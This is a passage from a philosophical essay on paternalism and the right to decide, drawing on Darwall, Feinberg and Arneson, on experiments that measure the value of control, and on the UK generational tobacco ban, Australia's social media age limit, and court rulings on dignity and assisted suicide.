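A right to decide also works differently from a good that should be maximized. Darwall shows this with an example in which a passer-by could interfere with A's choice, and the sight would shock B into giving up a plan to interfere with C in exactly the same way. A loses a choice if the passer-by interferes, and C loses one if he doesn't.

If what matters is how much autonomy or how little interference there is, the two outcomes are equally good, because each involves one interference. The passer-by then has no reason, on balance, to leave A alone. If A has a right not to be interfered with, the passer-by does have such a reason, even though B will then violate C's right. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same goal, such as fewer interferences, and agent-relative if it applies to each person's own conduct, such as a reason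 not to interfere with anyone themselves.

The difference is even clearer if B was going to interfere with both C and a fourth person, D. Anyone who wants to minimise interference should now interfere with A, because that means one violation instead of two. A's right still gives the passer-by a reason to refrain. Darwall notes that such requirements can be pro tanto, meaning they always count but other considerations can outweigh them. If B threatened a thousand people, a believer in rights might agree that the passer-by should interfere with A.

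Darwall's emphasis on who can complain to whom suggests why someone might be forbidden to violate a right even when doing so would prevent more violations of the same right. If the passer-by interferes, A can hold him to account. If he refrains, C has a complaint against B, who did the interfering, but it is much less clear that C has one against the passer-by. This makes sense of the pattern for people who already accept that A has this authority, but it gives a sceptic little reason to accept it. Darwall himself claims only that if people have a claim to autonomy simply as persons, they are accountable to one another for respecting it.

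The case matters for safety rules because A and C could be the same person at different ages. Suppose a young climber wants to go up a cliff without ropes. If he falls, he will lose every choice he would have made over the next fifty years, so a ban takes away one choice and may save thousands. This is a powerful argument for someone who wants to maximise autonomy, and it makes many safety rules look like ways to promote it. If the climber has a right to decide, he can reply that those later choices are his to risk. People who think his older self has claims against him will find this reply less convincing than A's, because A is being used to protect somebody else.

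### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure whether people value deciding for its own sake. This is difficult because people usually have another reason to keep a decision, which is that they expect to choose what suits them. Researchers therefore have to remove or measure that advantage.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a two-part method and tried it in Switzerland. In the first part, one participant, the principal, could keep control of a risky project or hand control to another participant, the agent. Whoever had control chose a version of the project and how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal also set the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be worth the same to her.

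In the second part, the researchers turned her two options into lotteries with the same payments and probabilities, without telling her where they came from. She named the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, illustrate the method with a hypothetical principal. Keeping control gives her an even chance of 195 points or 75, while delegating at her minimum gives her a 40 percent chance of 190 points and otherwise 100. She values the first lottery at 140 points and the second at 160. She treated the two as equal when control was at stake, so control must have been worth 20 points to her.

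Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued control in this way, and the average value was 27 points. Ferreira and colleagues then repeated the experiment in France and Japan with 274 principals. Of these, 86 faced a human agent, as in the original, and the rest took part in new versions with a computer program. Principals valued the lotteries based on delegation 13 to 25 percent more than those based on control, depending on the country and the version. About 89 percent of the principals put a positive value on control.

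In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to bet on a quiz answer being right, and let them pick either their own answer or a partner's. To distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence, they separately asked participants how likely each person was to answer correctly. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time if they cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. Strictly speaking, this measures a wish to depend on one's own performance, since participants made the decision themselves whichever way they bet.

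The averages hide large differences between people. In an earlier version of the quiz study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) found that the most common premium was zero and that a few people preferred to avoid control. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp studied these differences in 1,422 people online. They first gave each person ten choices between lotteries to find two that the person liked equally. They then offered the person a series of prices and bonuses for picking between the two personally instead of leaving the choice to another participant. Because the person liked both lotteries equally, choosing personally could not get them a lottery they liked more.

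| Willingness to pay to choose | Share of participants | Average amount, as share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Overall, choosing was worth about 5 percent of the expected value. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that such preferences were widespread in nine countries but differed starkly between them. Using a different design, Grüner and Rohde, in *The Value of Choice*, offered a large German sample either a lottery picked in advance or a further choice between two others. They estimated that people would on average pay to avoid the choice.

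### Does it matter who decides instead?

The daughter objects to what her parents do, which disrespects her in a way a coin cannot. If the preferences in these experiments reflected the same complaint, we would expect people to mind losing a decision to another person more than losing it to a machine.

The evidence on this conflicts. When Freundt and colleagues let participants delegate to a coin toss instead of a person, the average amount they would pay to choose fell by half. But Ferreira and colleagues found that principals wanted control about as much when the alternative was a computer program. They concluded that the only significant motive was self-reliance, meaning the desire to carry out one's own decision. They had expected people to dislike being subject to someone else's decision, but found no sign of it in either country. An earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with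 a different design, did find that independence from others mattered. In *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a thesis from Hamburg, people again valued deciding for its own sake, but aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive.

Many people like to decide for themselves, but it is uncertain how much of this preference comes from not wanting another person's judgment to replace their own. None of these experiments closely resembles the broccoli case, because participants mostly dealt with strangers over small sums of money, and the strangers were not telling them what was good for them.

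### From a preference to a right

These preferences suggest that the sum for the 100,000 riders left out a loss, because many people mind losing a choice even when they lose nothing else. The size of that loss is unknown, because the 5 percent figure comes from small lotteries and may not apply to helmets. The experiments also suggest that people trade control against other things. In the 2012 version of the quiz study, participants almost always took the better bet when their estimates for the two answers differed by more than 20 percentage points. A large enough gain in safety could therefore outweigh this preference, just as it could outweigh Mill's benefits.

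A right does not depend on how much its owner would pay for it. Someone who would sell his vote for a few dollars has the same right to vote as everyone else. Similarly, the 27.1 percent who paid to avoid choosing have as strong a claim to run their own lives as the majority who paid to choose. Wanting something badly does not create a right to it either. Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether people valued power over others, and found no significant positive effect. Nobody would have taken even a strong effect as evidence of a right to rule other people.

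People who dislike choosing may still object to paternalism. Every participant who delegated could have kept the decision but chose not to. They decided who would choose for them, which a person under a compulsory rule cannot do.

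## Which choices are voluntary enough to protect

The right to decide, as Darwall describes it, belongs to competent adults, but they sometimes choose at gunpoint, in a rage or by mistake, so anyone who defends the right has to say which of their choices it protects. Feinberg worked on an answer from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. The American philosopher Richard Arneson considers Feinberg's answer the best available case against hard paternalism, but thinks it fails.

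### A person as a sovereign state

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and was first used in English for states. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) builds his theory on a comparison between people and states. A region such as Scotland governs itself only as far as the central government lets it, but an independent country governs its territory by right. Feinberg thinks competent adults have authority over their own lives as independent countries do over their territory, and he calls this personal sovereignty.

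A person's territory includes their body, some space around it, their property, and major life decisions, such as which career to follow and whether to marry. Feinberg draws its border roughly where Mill did, around decisions that directly affect only the person who makes them. Suppose a bachelor drinks himself into a stupor every evening but goes to work fresh the next morning. His colleagues may feel sad for him, and he may contribute less to the economy than he could. But it would be preposterous for one country to invade another for reasons like these, and Feinberg thinks interfering with the bachelor is no better.

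Feinberg also calls sovereignty "an all or nothing concept". A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, as does a squadron of fighter jets over its capital, though the jets are more serious. He therefore rejects the idea that a seat-belt law is a small loss of sovereignty that a gain in safety can outweigh. He advises anyone who wants to allow such laws to define personal sovereignty more narrowly, so that it covers only the critical decisions about a life and protects those absolutely.

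Countries and persons differ in one way that helps Feinberg's case. An army may enter a country to stop a massacre because the victims have rights of their own. A person's organs and desires have no rights, so nobody can intervene on their behalf. The closest thing to an oppressed minority within a person is their future self, and Arneson explains that Feinberg gives the present self authority over it. If young adults start smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, the likely regret does not make their choice less voluntary.

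### What makes a choice less voluntary

Personal sovereignty covers only choices that are voluntary enough. Five things make a choice less voluntary. The example of factual error below is Feinberg's, and the others are invented.

| What reduces voluntariness | Example |
|---|---|
| Duress | A man signs away his savings because a lender has threatened him |
| Factual error | Someone sprinkles arsenic on scrambled eggs, thinking it is salt |
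| Clouded emotion | A woman resigns from her job in a fury after a quarrel |
| Faulty reasoning | A gambler doubles his stake because he thinks he is due a win |
| Haste | A tourist dives off a pier without looking at the water |

Few choices are free of all five, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. Others should let a slightly drunk man order a second pudding that he would refuse when sober, but a surgeon should not accept his consent to an amputation.

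In his early work, Feinberg argues that if John Doe is about to chop off his own hand with an axe, anyone may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would do such a thing voluntarily. But Doe must then have a chance to show a tribunal that his choice is voluntary. The stranger and more harmful the choice, the stricter the standard of evidence. The tribunal must determine whether the choice is really his, and may not stop him merely because the choice is unwise.

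Feinberg also imagines a patient, Richard Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes that the drug is harmless, the doctor may refuse, since Roe is not choosing the harm. If he says he wants to be harmed, he must convince a panel that he is in his right mind. The hardest case is when Roe knows the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a painful death, his decision to take it would be strong evidence that something was wrong with his choice. Choosing a drug like nicotine, with a grave risk of disease after twenty or thirty years, would not be such evidence, because many rational people knowingly accept that risk. The state could then warn smokers constantly and tax smoking, but could not forbid it.

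Deciding which choices are voluntary enough to protect depends on distinguishing unreasonable choices from involuntary ones. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) calls it unreasonable to leave a seat belt unfastened, but says thousands of rational people judge the belt not worth the trouble. Some people sincerely prefer a short, exciting life to a long, careful one. In support, he quotes Arneson, who argued in 1980 against forcing psychotherapy on Heathcliff, the hero of *Wuthering Heights*, to cure his self-destructive passion. Arneson has since changed his mind and says he did not defend the earlier view very consistently or successfully.

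Feinberg gives no formula for how voluntary a choice must be to deserve protection. He rejects Aristotle's definition of voluntary action as too low a standard, because infants and animals can meet it. Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice is too high a standard, since it would exclude people who act spontaneously and entirely in character. Officials have a lot of discretion between these two standards. They are supposed to judge only how someone chose, but they must first decide how bad the outcome would be to know how voluntary the choice must be. If they think badly enough of a way of life, they can set a standard that almost nobody who chooses it will meet.

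### Would sovereignty protect foolish choices too?

Arneson objects that the comparison between persons and countries supports a stronger conclusion than Feinberg wants. A country may base its policies on dreams and false theories. Even if the Mexican government had its facts wrong, the United States would violate Mexican sovereignty by sending in troops. If persons are sovereign in the same way, they should be free to make hasty and misinformed choices too. The comparison then supports what Arneson calls hard antipaternalism, which protects every uncoerced choice by a competent adult that does not wrong anyone else.

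Feinberg replies that involuntary choices are "the genuine choices of no one at all", so stopping them is like protecting someone from a stranger. Arneson thinks this is an exaggeration. A man who impulsively races his car along a foggy road may be acting just as he usually does, and may be proud of being that sort of person. If someone stops him, he can sincerely protest that it is his own life.

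Feinberg could give a better reply by keeping the comparison with countries. A forged decree is not an act of the state, and neither, arguably, is a treaty that a president signs at gunpoint, so even national sovereignty requires some way of telling which acts are the sovereign's own. This reply works for duress and for the arsenic, since the person at breakfast never decided to eat poison. It works less well for haste or bad reasoning, because a foolish law that a parliament passes in a hurry is still that country's law. The comparison therefore supports a narrower soft paternalism than Feinberg's. He would need another argument to justify stopping the driver in the fog for longer than it takes to check that the driver means it, and the obvious one is concern for the driver's welfare.

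### A slight intrusion and an enormous harm

Rights protect interests, even tiny ones. Arneson's right not to be robbed covers his spare shirt button. A right against paternalism likewise covers both a seat-belt law and the commands of a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice in life. He concludes that no right is absolute, and that others should intrude when the intrusion is slight enough and the harm the person would otherwise suffer is bad enough. He calls refusing to do so "fanaticism".

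Arneson's hardest example is Tom, a competent young man who wants to die after a disappointment, such as losing a job or a partner, or seeing somebody else adopt the pet rabbit he wanted. Tom knows that he will get over it. Feinberg's theory still gives him a right to act on his choice if it is voluntary enough, and Arneson feels that "something has gone radically wrong".

Feinberg's theory would let rescuers stop any real Tom, at least temporarily. The harm is as grave and irreversible as possible, so the choice would have to be highly voluntary, and Feinberg always presumes that a wish to die is involuntary until someone shows otherwise. Rescuers could therefore keep Tom safe while others looked into his state of mind, and they would very probably find distress that clouded his judgment. The example is a problem for the theory only if Tom passes every test, because rescuers would then have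 to let him go ahead. Feinberg accepted that consequence, and called a similar case the "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal.

Feinberg later weakened his claim that personal sovereignty is absolute. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, compares Feinberg's statements from 1986 and 1988. In 1986 Feinberg denied that any interference with personal sovereignty could be trivial. In 1988 he allowed that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for a prohibition, though a very slight one that rarely if ever prevails. Feinberg considered this concession trivial, but Pope thinks it replaced an absolute right with a balancing of reasons.

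Pope is right about the form of the theory. Once a reason for interfering has any weight, a large enough harm and a small enough intrusion could in principle justify interfering. But conceding this need not change Feinberg's verdict on many actual laws. The right to decide becomes a consideration that always counts and usually outweighs the reasons for interfering, so an interference can be a pro tanto wrong even when it is justified.

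### Red clothing in the hunting season

A law might require people who walk in the woods during hunting season to wear bright red, so that hunters do not shoot them by accident. Feinberg tries to justify such a law on non-paternalistic grounds, although it looks like sensible paternalism. Some walkers would not think of the danger, so their choice of clothing would not be voluntary enough to protect. Others would end up in hospital at public expense, and the hunters who shot them would suffer terrible remorse.

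Arneson removes these reasons one at a time. He supposes that everyone knows the danger, and that some young people go without red because they enjoy flaunting the risk. He also supposes that the state makes them buy insurance that covers every injury, and that the hunters take proper care and have no sympathy for "these young fools", so an accident wouldn't trouble them. Arneson still finds the law obviously sensible, and he infers that the harm to the walkers themselves is enough to justify it.

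Arneson's changes to the example also affect what the law takes away. An ordinary walker loses nothing by putting on a red jacket and would be glad of the reminder. Arneson's walkers go into the woods for the thrill, which the law removes. They resemble people who climb without ropes, and someone who approves of the clothing law may well hesitate to ban that kind of climbing. The law may therefore seem obviously right partly because readers still picture the ordinary walker, whom Arneson has excluded from the example.

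Feinberg can add that he was writing principles for real legislators, who never face a case this tidy. Arneson answers that a right nobody may ever override has to hold in far-fetched cases too. This is a fair objection to the absolute right Feinberg defended in 1986, but a weaker one to his 1988 position, which would let him accept the walkers' safety as a reason for the law while denying that it is a strong enough reason.

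### Who gains from a right to choose badly?

Some people choose well and others choose badly because of luck in their genes and upbringing. Arneson points out that someone who always chose perfectly would gain almost nothing from paternalistic laws, whereas bad choosers could gain a lot over a lifetime. Soft paternalism stops some of their mistakes but not the voluntary ones. Bad choosers also tend to be worse off already. Arneson therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers".

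Suppose a rule takes one unit of welfare from each of 90 good choosers and gives eight units to each of 10 bad choosers. It does more harm than good overall, since 90 units are lost and 80 gained. But if justice gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, here the bad choosers, and each unit they gain counts as one and a half, the gains rise to 120 and the rule is justified on balance. The right to make one's own decisions rules it out under both calculations.

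Feinberg's theory leaves some room to help bad choosers. He accepted warnings, regulation, and taxes meant to discourage smoking for the smoker's own good. He could also say that bad choosers have the most to lose if society overrules people for poor judgment, because they are the ones it will overrule. Arneson acknowledges that his argument concerns welfare, which is only one part of morality, and someone who believes in a right to decide can admit that the right does some harm and still keep it. Still, the harm is real, and it falls mostly on people who are not to blame for choosing badly.

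### Cigarettes for people born from 2009

The Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 will soon test these arguments in Britain. According to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated 2026), from 1 January 2027 nobody in the UK may sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal products for smoking to people born in 2009 or later, however old they are, and adults may not buy these things for them. Councils can fine or prosecute shopkeepers who break the rule. People born before 2009 can still buy cigarettes, and shops can still sell vapes to anyone aged 18 or over.

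New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before the sales ban began. The Maldives has had a generational ban since November 2025, covering people born from 2007 onward. Ireland's health department is considering a ban by date of birth, The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026) reported in August. The following month, Finnerty's *Fianna Fáil TD wants to create "smokefree generation"* (2026) described an Irish member's bill that would ban sales of tobacco and all other nicotine products to people born after 2009. The Canadian Press's *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (2026) reported on a campaign for a ban in Canada.

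A soft paternalist can support much of the British law in its early years. About 83 percent of smokers start in their teens, according to the NHS, and starting early makes addiction more likely and quitting harder. Teenagers often choose hastily, and a habit that began this way may never become fully voluntary. These reasons support banning sales to 18-year-olds, and perhaps to 21- or 25-year-olds.

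The oldest people under the ban will turn forty on 1 January 2049. One of them might be a woman who has never smoked, knows the risks, and would like a cigar at her daughter's wedding. None of Feinberg's five factors need apply to her. Even if the state may presume that people don't take up tobacco voluntarily, Feinberg insists that they must be able to prove otherwise, and the law gives her no way to do so. Her neighbour, born a day earlier, can buy the cigar legally, though one day's difference in age cannot determine whether a choice is voluntary. The argument from later regret is also much weaker for her, because at forty she is much closer to being the older self it was meant to protect.

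Defenders of the ban could say that it protects teenagers, who often get cigarettes from slightly older friends. Under a fixed limit of 18, a girl of 17 may have a friend of 19 who can buy them for her, but once the ban has run for a few years, a friend of that age can't buy them either. However, a limit of 25 would separate most teenagers from legal buyers nearly as well. Defenders could also say that a line by date of birth spares people who are already addicted, which explains why the neighbour keeps his choice but doesn't explain why the woman loses hers. Passive smoking and the cost of treatment are reasons to restrict them both equally, so for a woman like her the law is hard paternalism.

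It matters somewhat that the law punishes shopkeepers and not smokers. Arneson reports that Feinberg accepted paternalistic taxes but not paternalistic criminal laws, because criminal law condemns and imprisons people. The woman at the wedding faces neither condemnation nor prison. But Feinberg also held that nobody wrongs an adult by doing what that adult has freely consented to, so he would have no reason to punish the shopkeeper for her sake. Unlike this law, a tax would also leave her able to buy the cigar.

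The law is hard paternalism, but that does not make it wrong. Arneson's reasoning applies well to it because the intrusion is modest and the harm is enormous. Nicotine remains available in vapes, nobody has to give up a legal habit, and smoking kills around 75,000 people a year in the UK. *New year, new smokefree future*, by the campaigning charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050, and that the policy will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. That averages about 2,100 a year, though most of the benefit will probably come late because smoking usually takes decades to kill.

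These are forecasts about a law that has not yet taken effect. Writing for a libertarian think tank, Bentley (2026) argues in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes* that generational bans undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. If a large illegal market develops, the ban will save fewer lives, and people who weigh benefits against drawbacks, as Conly does, may turn against it. Someone who shares Feinberg's view of smoking would oppose the ban on adults even if every forecast came true.

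### Age limits for children

Age limits for children are easier to defend in principle, because Mill and Feinberg both exempt children from their defence of liberty. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The government likened the rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Both limits assume that judgment improves with age, and both stop applying once a person reaches a set age. By contrast, someone born in 2009 will never be old enough to buy cigarettes in Britain.

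Any single age limit will be wrong for some children, since some 14-year-olds have better judgment than some 17-year-olds. Testing each child would be fairer in principle, but slow, intrusive and easy to manipulate. An age limit's mistakes are easier to accept when it restricts each child for only a few years. But Feinberg warned that children past a certain point had better not be "treated as children", or they will never become responsible adults, and a 15-year-old is closer to that point than a 10-year-old.

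Australia's social media ban for under-16s has so far changed less than its supporters hoped. The online safety regulator's first data, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), show that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March. The share who used a platform at all, even without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or made new ones, which the regulator blamed on weak age checks. Platforms can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, and the government plans to double that maximum.

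Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study in which researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it began. After three months, more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29 percent had used someone else's. Daily use stayed the same among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would also have risen at 14 and 15 without the ban, the ban may have reduced it by slightly more than the small fall suggests, but the sample is too small to be sure.

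Weak enforcement weakens the case for the rule, though it doesn't make the rule disrespectful to children. The lack of evidence about harm also weakens the case, since both studies' early results cover how much children use social media, not whether they are better off. Feinberg thought that even a child's choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to think them dangerous, so immaturity alone cannot justify an age limit. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) notes that the regulator's figures come from a two-year study. The study's later results will matter more if they show whether children who lost their accounts are sleeping better, feeling less anxious, or missing their friends.

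## What dignity means, and when it supports or limits choice

Opponents of paternalism often say that overruling competent adults for their own good offends their dignity. Others appeal to dignity to justify forbidding things that competent adults freely choose to do. Courts have accepted both arguments, partly because "dignity" has several meanings.

### Worth, rank, bearing and self-worth

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasts dignity with price. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, as one banknote can replace another, and dignity if it has no equivalent. Kant thought people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law, so it does not depend on how useful or clever they are.

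Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity: high rank. Nobles, bishops and judges had dignity, and the law gave them special protection. English creditors, for example, could not jail a peer for debt. Waldron argues that modern societies have extended this high rank to everyone instead of abolishing it.

The word can also mean a dignified bearing or condition, such as being composed, clean and in control of one's body. In *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses dignity in roughly this sense, as a kind of excellence that comes in degrees. Finally, the word can mean a person's sense of self-worth.

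A hospital patient in a gown that opens at the back looks less dignified than the doctor beside his bed. He may feel humiliated or find it funny, but his worth and his standing as a person are the same as before. If his doctors operate without asking him, they ignore that standing, even if he looks dignified throughout and never finds out.

An argument against paternalism must rest on dignity in the sense of standing, which every competent adult has equally and nobody loses by choosing badly. Dignity of bearing can't support the argument, because protecting people often improves their bearing. Self-worth can't support it either. Feeling belittled is a real loss, but a paternalist can treat it as a loss of welfare and weigh it against the gain in safety. An objection based on hurt feelings also doesn't rule out hiding medicine in a patient's food, as long as the patient never notices.

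Dignity counts against paternalism only if it includes authority, meaning a right to decide, as well as worth beyond price. Worth alone would be a reason to protect people more, just as a museum may keep a priceless painting behind bulletproof glass. Waldron's account can include this authority because he treats dignity as a high rank, which usually carries powers as well as protections. Kant's can include it because he thinks people have their worth through their capacity for self-government.

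Neither account settles how far the authority extends. High rank can bring restrictions. For example, a judge may not sell her verdicts or behave frivolously in court. Kant thought it wrong to kill oneself, or even to sell a tooth, because people who do this treat themselves as mere things. But he held that other people may not enforce these duties to oneself, which fits his hostility to paternal government.

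### Dignity as empowerment and as constraint

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), the legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish two opposed conceptions of dignity. Dignity as empowerment is the basis of people's rights, so it protects their choices, and they can normally waive that protection. Dignity as constraint limits what anyone may do, even to themselves or to someone who consents.

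Beyleveld and Brownsword use a theory by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth to specify what dignity means. Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that acting requires, and must therefore claim a right to them. To be consistent, he argues, they must grant the same right to other people, who also act for purposes. Critics doubt that needing something gives a person a right to it. The theory protects well-being as well as freedom, so it gives some support to safety rules unless people can waive that protection.

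The two conceptions explain why opponents in the same debate can both appeal to dignity. Jordan (2010), in *Bioethics and "Human Dignity"*, notes that followers of Kant use the term to mean autonomy, while others use it to mean the sanctity of life. An essay in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a 2008 collection from President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, gives assisted suicide as an example. Supporters want to let people die with dignity, while opponents consider intentional killing a direct assault on dignity, even when the motive is mercy.

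### The ban on dwarf tossing

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began performing in nightclub shows in which customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. He wore protective gear. In October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show there. The following month the interior ministry called for bans across France, citing, among other things, the European prohibition on degrading treatment.

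Wackenheim won at first. In February 1992 a court in Versailles annulled the mayor's order because nothing suggested that the show would cause a disturbance. The court held that even if the show was degrading, a mayor needed a particular local reason to ban it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support* that Wackenheim would go back to work the next month. In October a court in Marseille annulled a similar ban in Aix-en-Provence because it found that the activity did not offend human dignity.

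The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed both decisions in October 1995. It held that dwarf tossing offended human dignity and that respect for dignity is part of public order. Mayors could therefore ban the shows without a particular local reason, despite the freedom to work. The company that ran the shows stopped them, and Wackenheim lost his job.

He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights. Its decision, *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), records his argument that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job. France replied that the bans protected his right to respect for his dignity. The committee declared most of his complaints inadmissible and considered only whether France had discriminated against him. It found no discrimination. The ban covered only people with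 dwarfism, but for an objective reason, since nobody else could be thrown. The committee also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, which could include dignity. It did not directly decide whether a competent adult may waive his own dignity.

The justification for the ban depends on whose dignity it protected. If it was Wackenheim's own, the ban was moral paternalism, because officials overruled his judgment about what degraded him, not about what was physically safe. If the ban protected other people with dwarfism, whom the audience might learn to treat as objects, it prevented harm to others. This is a better reason, because Wackenheim could not consent on their behalf, but neither the Council of State nor the committee relied on evidence that the shows had this effect. If the ban protected the dignity of humanity in general, it was close to legal moralism. Wackenheim's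 lawyer suspected this and asked whether mayors would now become censors of public morality.

France also argued that the indignity came specifically from the performers' physical characteristics, which makes the ban hard to defend as respect for equal rank. Stunt performers of average height are allowed to let people throw them about for money, but the state barred Wackenheim from similar work because of his body.

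### The right to choose one's own death

In December 2015 Germany made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to provide help with suicide as a "professionalised service". This covered any help that someone intended to offer repeatedly. Relatives and close friends who helped in a single case remained exempt. Seriously ill people who wanted such help challenged the law, as did doctors, lawyers, and associations that had offered it. Two of the complainants died before the court ruled.

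The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* declared the law void. The court combined the first article of the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable, with the right to develop one's personality freely. It held that the state may not turn a person into a "mere object" of its action, a principle it had also used against a law on shooting down hijacked aircraft. The court reasoned that people must be able to live by their own idea of themselves, and that no decision matters more to that idea than whether to go on living. It concluded that people have a right to end their own lives and to accept help from someone willing to give it.

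The court refused to limit this right to people who are seriously ill, because the state would then have to judge people's motives by a standard other than their own. It also rejected the argument that people who end their lives give up their dignity by destroying the basis of all self-determination. In the court's view, a person who freely decides to die acts as a conscious subject to the end. It said that dignity "is the very reason for self-determination", not a limit on it.

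However, the right covers only free decisions. A decision is free only if the person knows the alternatives, is under no undue pressure, has a lasting wish to die, and has no acute mental disorder distorting their will. Experts told the court that about 90 percent of people who die by suicide have a psychological condition, though depression limits the capacity to consent in only about 20 to 25 percent. They also said that 80 to 90 percent of people who survive an unpremeditated attempt later consider it a mistake.

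The court therefore accepted that the state has a duty to protect people from decisions they do not make freely. It also found it plausible that professional services could put pressure on old and ill people, although no study had proved this. But the law left people with almost no practical way to exercise their right. Few doctors were willing to help, and most regional medical associations forbade them to, according to the court's press release, *Criminalisation of assisted suicide services unconstitutional* (2020). The legislature may still regulate such services and try to prevent suicide, for example by improving palliative care, and nobody has to assist in a suicide.

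The judgment is close to soft paternalism. It allows strong protection against involuntary choices, and it accepts the same consequence for people like Arneson's Tom that Feinberg accepted. In *The right to a self-determined death*, Horn connects the judgment with a debate in post-war Germany that has focused on patients' self-determination.

The German court's reasoning would have given Wackenheim a good argument, since it refused to measure a person's choice by society's values. In the French case, officials decided for everyone what was degrading. But the decisions conflict less directly than they seem to. The German court held that the more a person's conduct involves other people, the less protection it has, and a nightclub show is a public event. Choosing a job is also usually less important to someone's identity than deciding whether to live. A German mayor could have used both points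 to defend a ban, but would still have had to explain why Wackenheim's own view of his dignity counted for so little.

### Offending dignity without disrespecting autonomy

Medical ethicists often take respect for autonomy to mean leaving alone every choice by a competent, informed and uncoerced person. The physician Michael Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, thinks this makes autonomy too easy to achieve. In his view, autonomous people think critically about their basic values, listen to others' reasons and try to fit their choices into a coherent life. Competent people can fail to do any of this, which he calls "botched autonomy". He argues that suppressing the self-harming acts that result does not disrespect their autonomy, because the acts were not autonomous, but does offend their dignity.

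Barilan supports this by comparing an incompetent patient with dementia to a competent but reckless patient. Both may suffer if doctors force treatment on them. Doctors may still treat the patient with dementia if the treatment is vital, but they hesitate to force it on the competent one. Respect for autonomy cannot explain the difference, since neither patient is making an autonomous choice. Barilan's explanation is that the competent patient has a capacity for autonomy, which deserves respect even when the patient isn't using it.

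Barilan's main example is an alcoholic whom passers-by find drunk in the street. They may take him in once or twice, clean him up and keep him away from drink. Once it is clear that he is competent and freely lives this way, they must not take advantage of his stupor to do it again. Washing him by force would give him a more respectable bearing, but Barilan thinks they treat him better as a human being if they leave him in his own vomit, because forced washing disregards his standing.

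Barilan describes leaving the alcoholic alone as recognition respect, an idea he takes from Darwall. It means giving proper weight to someone's standing as a person, whatever one thinks of their merits. Other people owe the alcoholic this restraint and should try to persuade him to change, but they have no duty to help him carry out self-destructive choices. By contrast, Barilan thinks people have some duty to support one another's autonomous projects, even ones they don't share.

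Barilan also argues that coercion takes away a person's chance to reform, or to do something admirable, on their own initiative. This is a weaker reason for leaving the alcoholic alone, because he may die on the street before he can reform. Barilan accepts that the benefit of a single intervention may outweigh the insult to someone's dignity, but he rejects continuing coercion, deceit or manipulation of competent people merely for their own good.

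Barilan's disagreement with Darwall is partly about words, because Barilan uses "autonomy" to mean an achievement and Darwall uses it to mean a claim. Both could object to washing the alcoholic by force, differing only in how they describe the wrong.

But Barilan's other examples show that dignity covers more than choice. Patients with dementia should have decent clothes even if they cannot tell clean pyjamas from dirty rags. Hospitals should call patients by name, not number, and keep their records confidential even if the patients would never understand a breach. Dignity is also a reason to let people who are not competent move about and do as they like, but this reason gives way to their vital interests. So dignity does not rule out paternalism toward everyone, but counts most heavily against it when the person is competent.

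### Does the word add anything?

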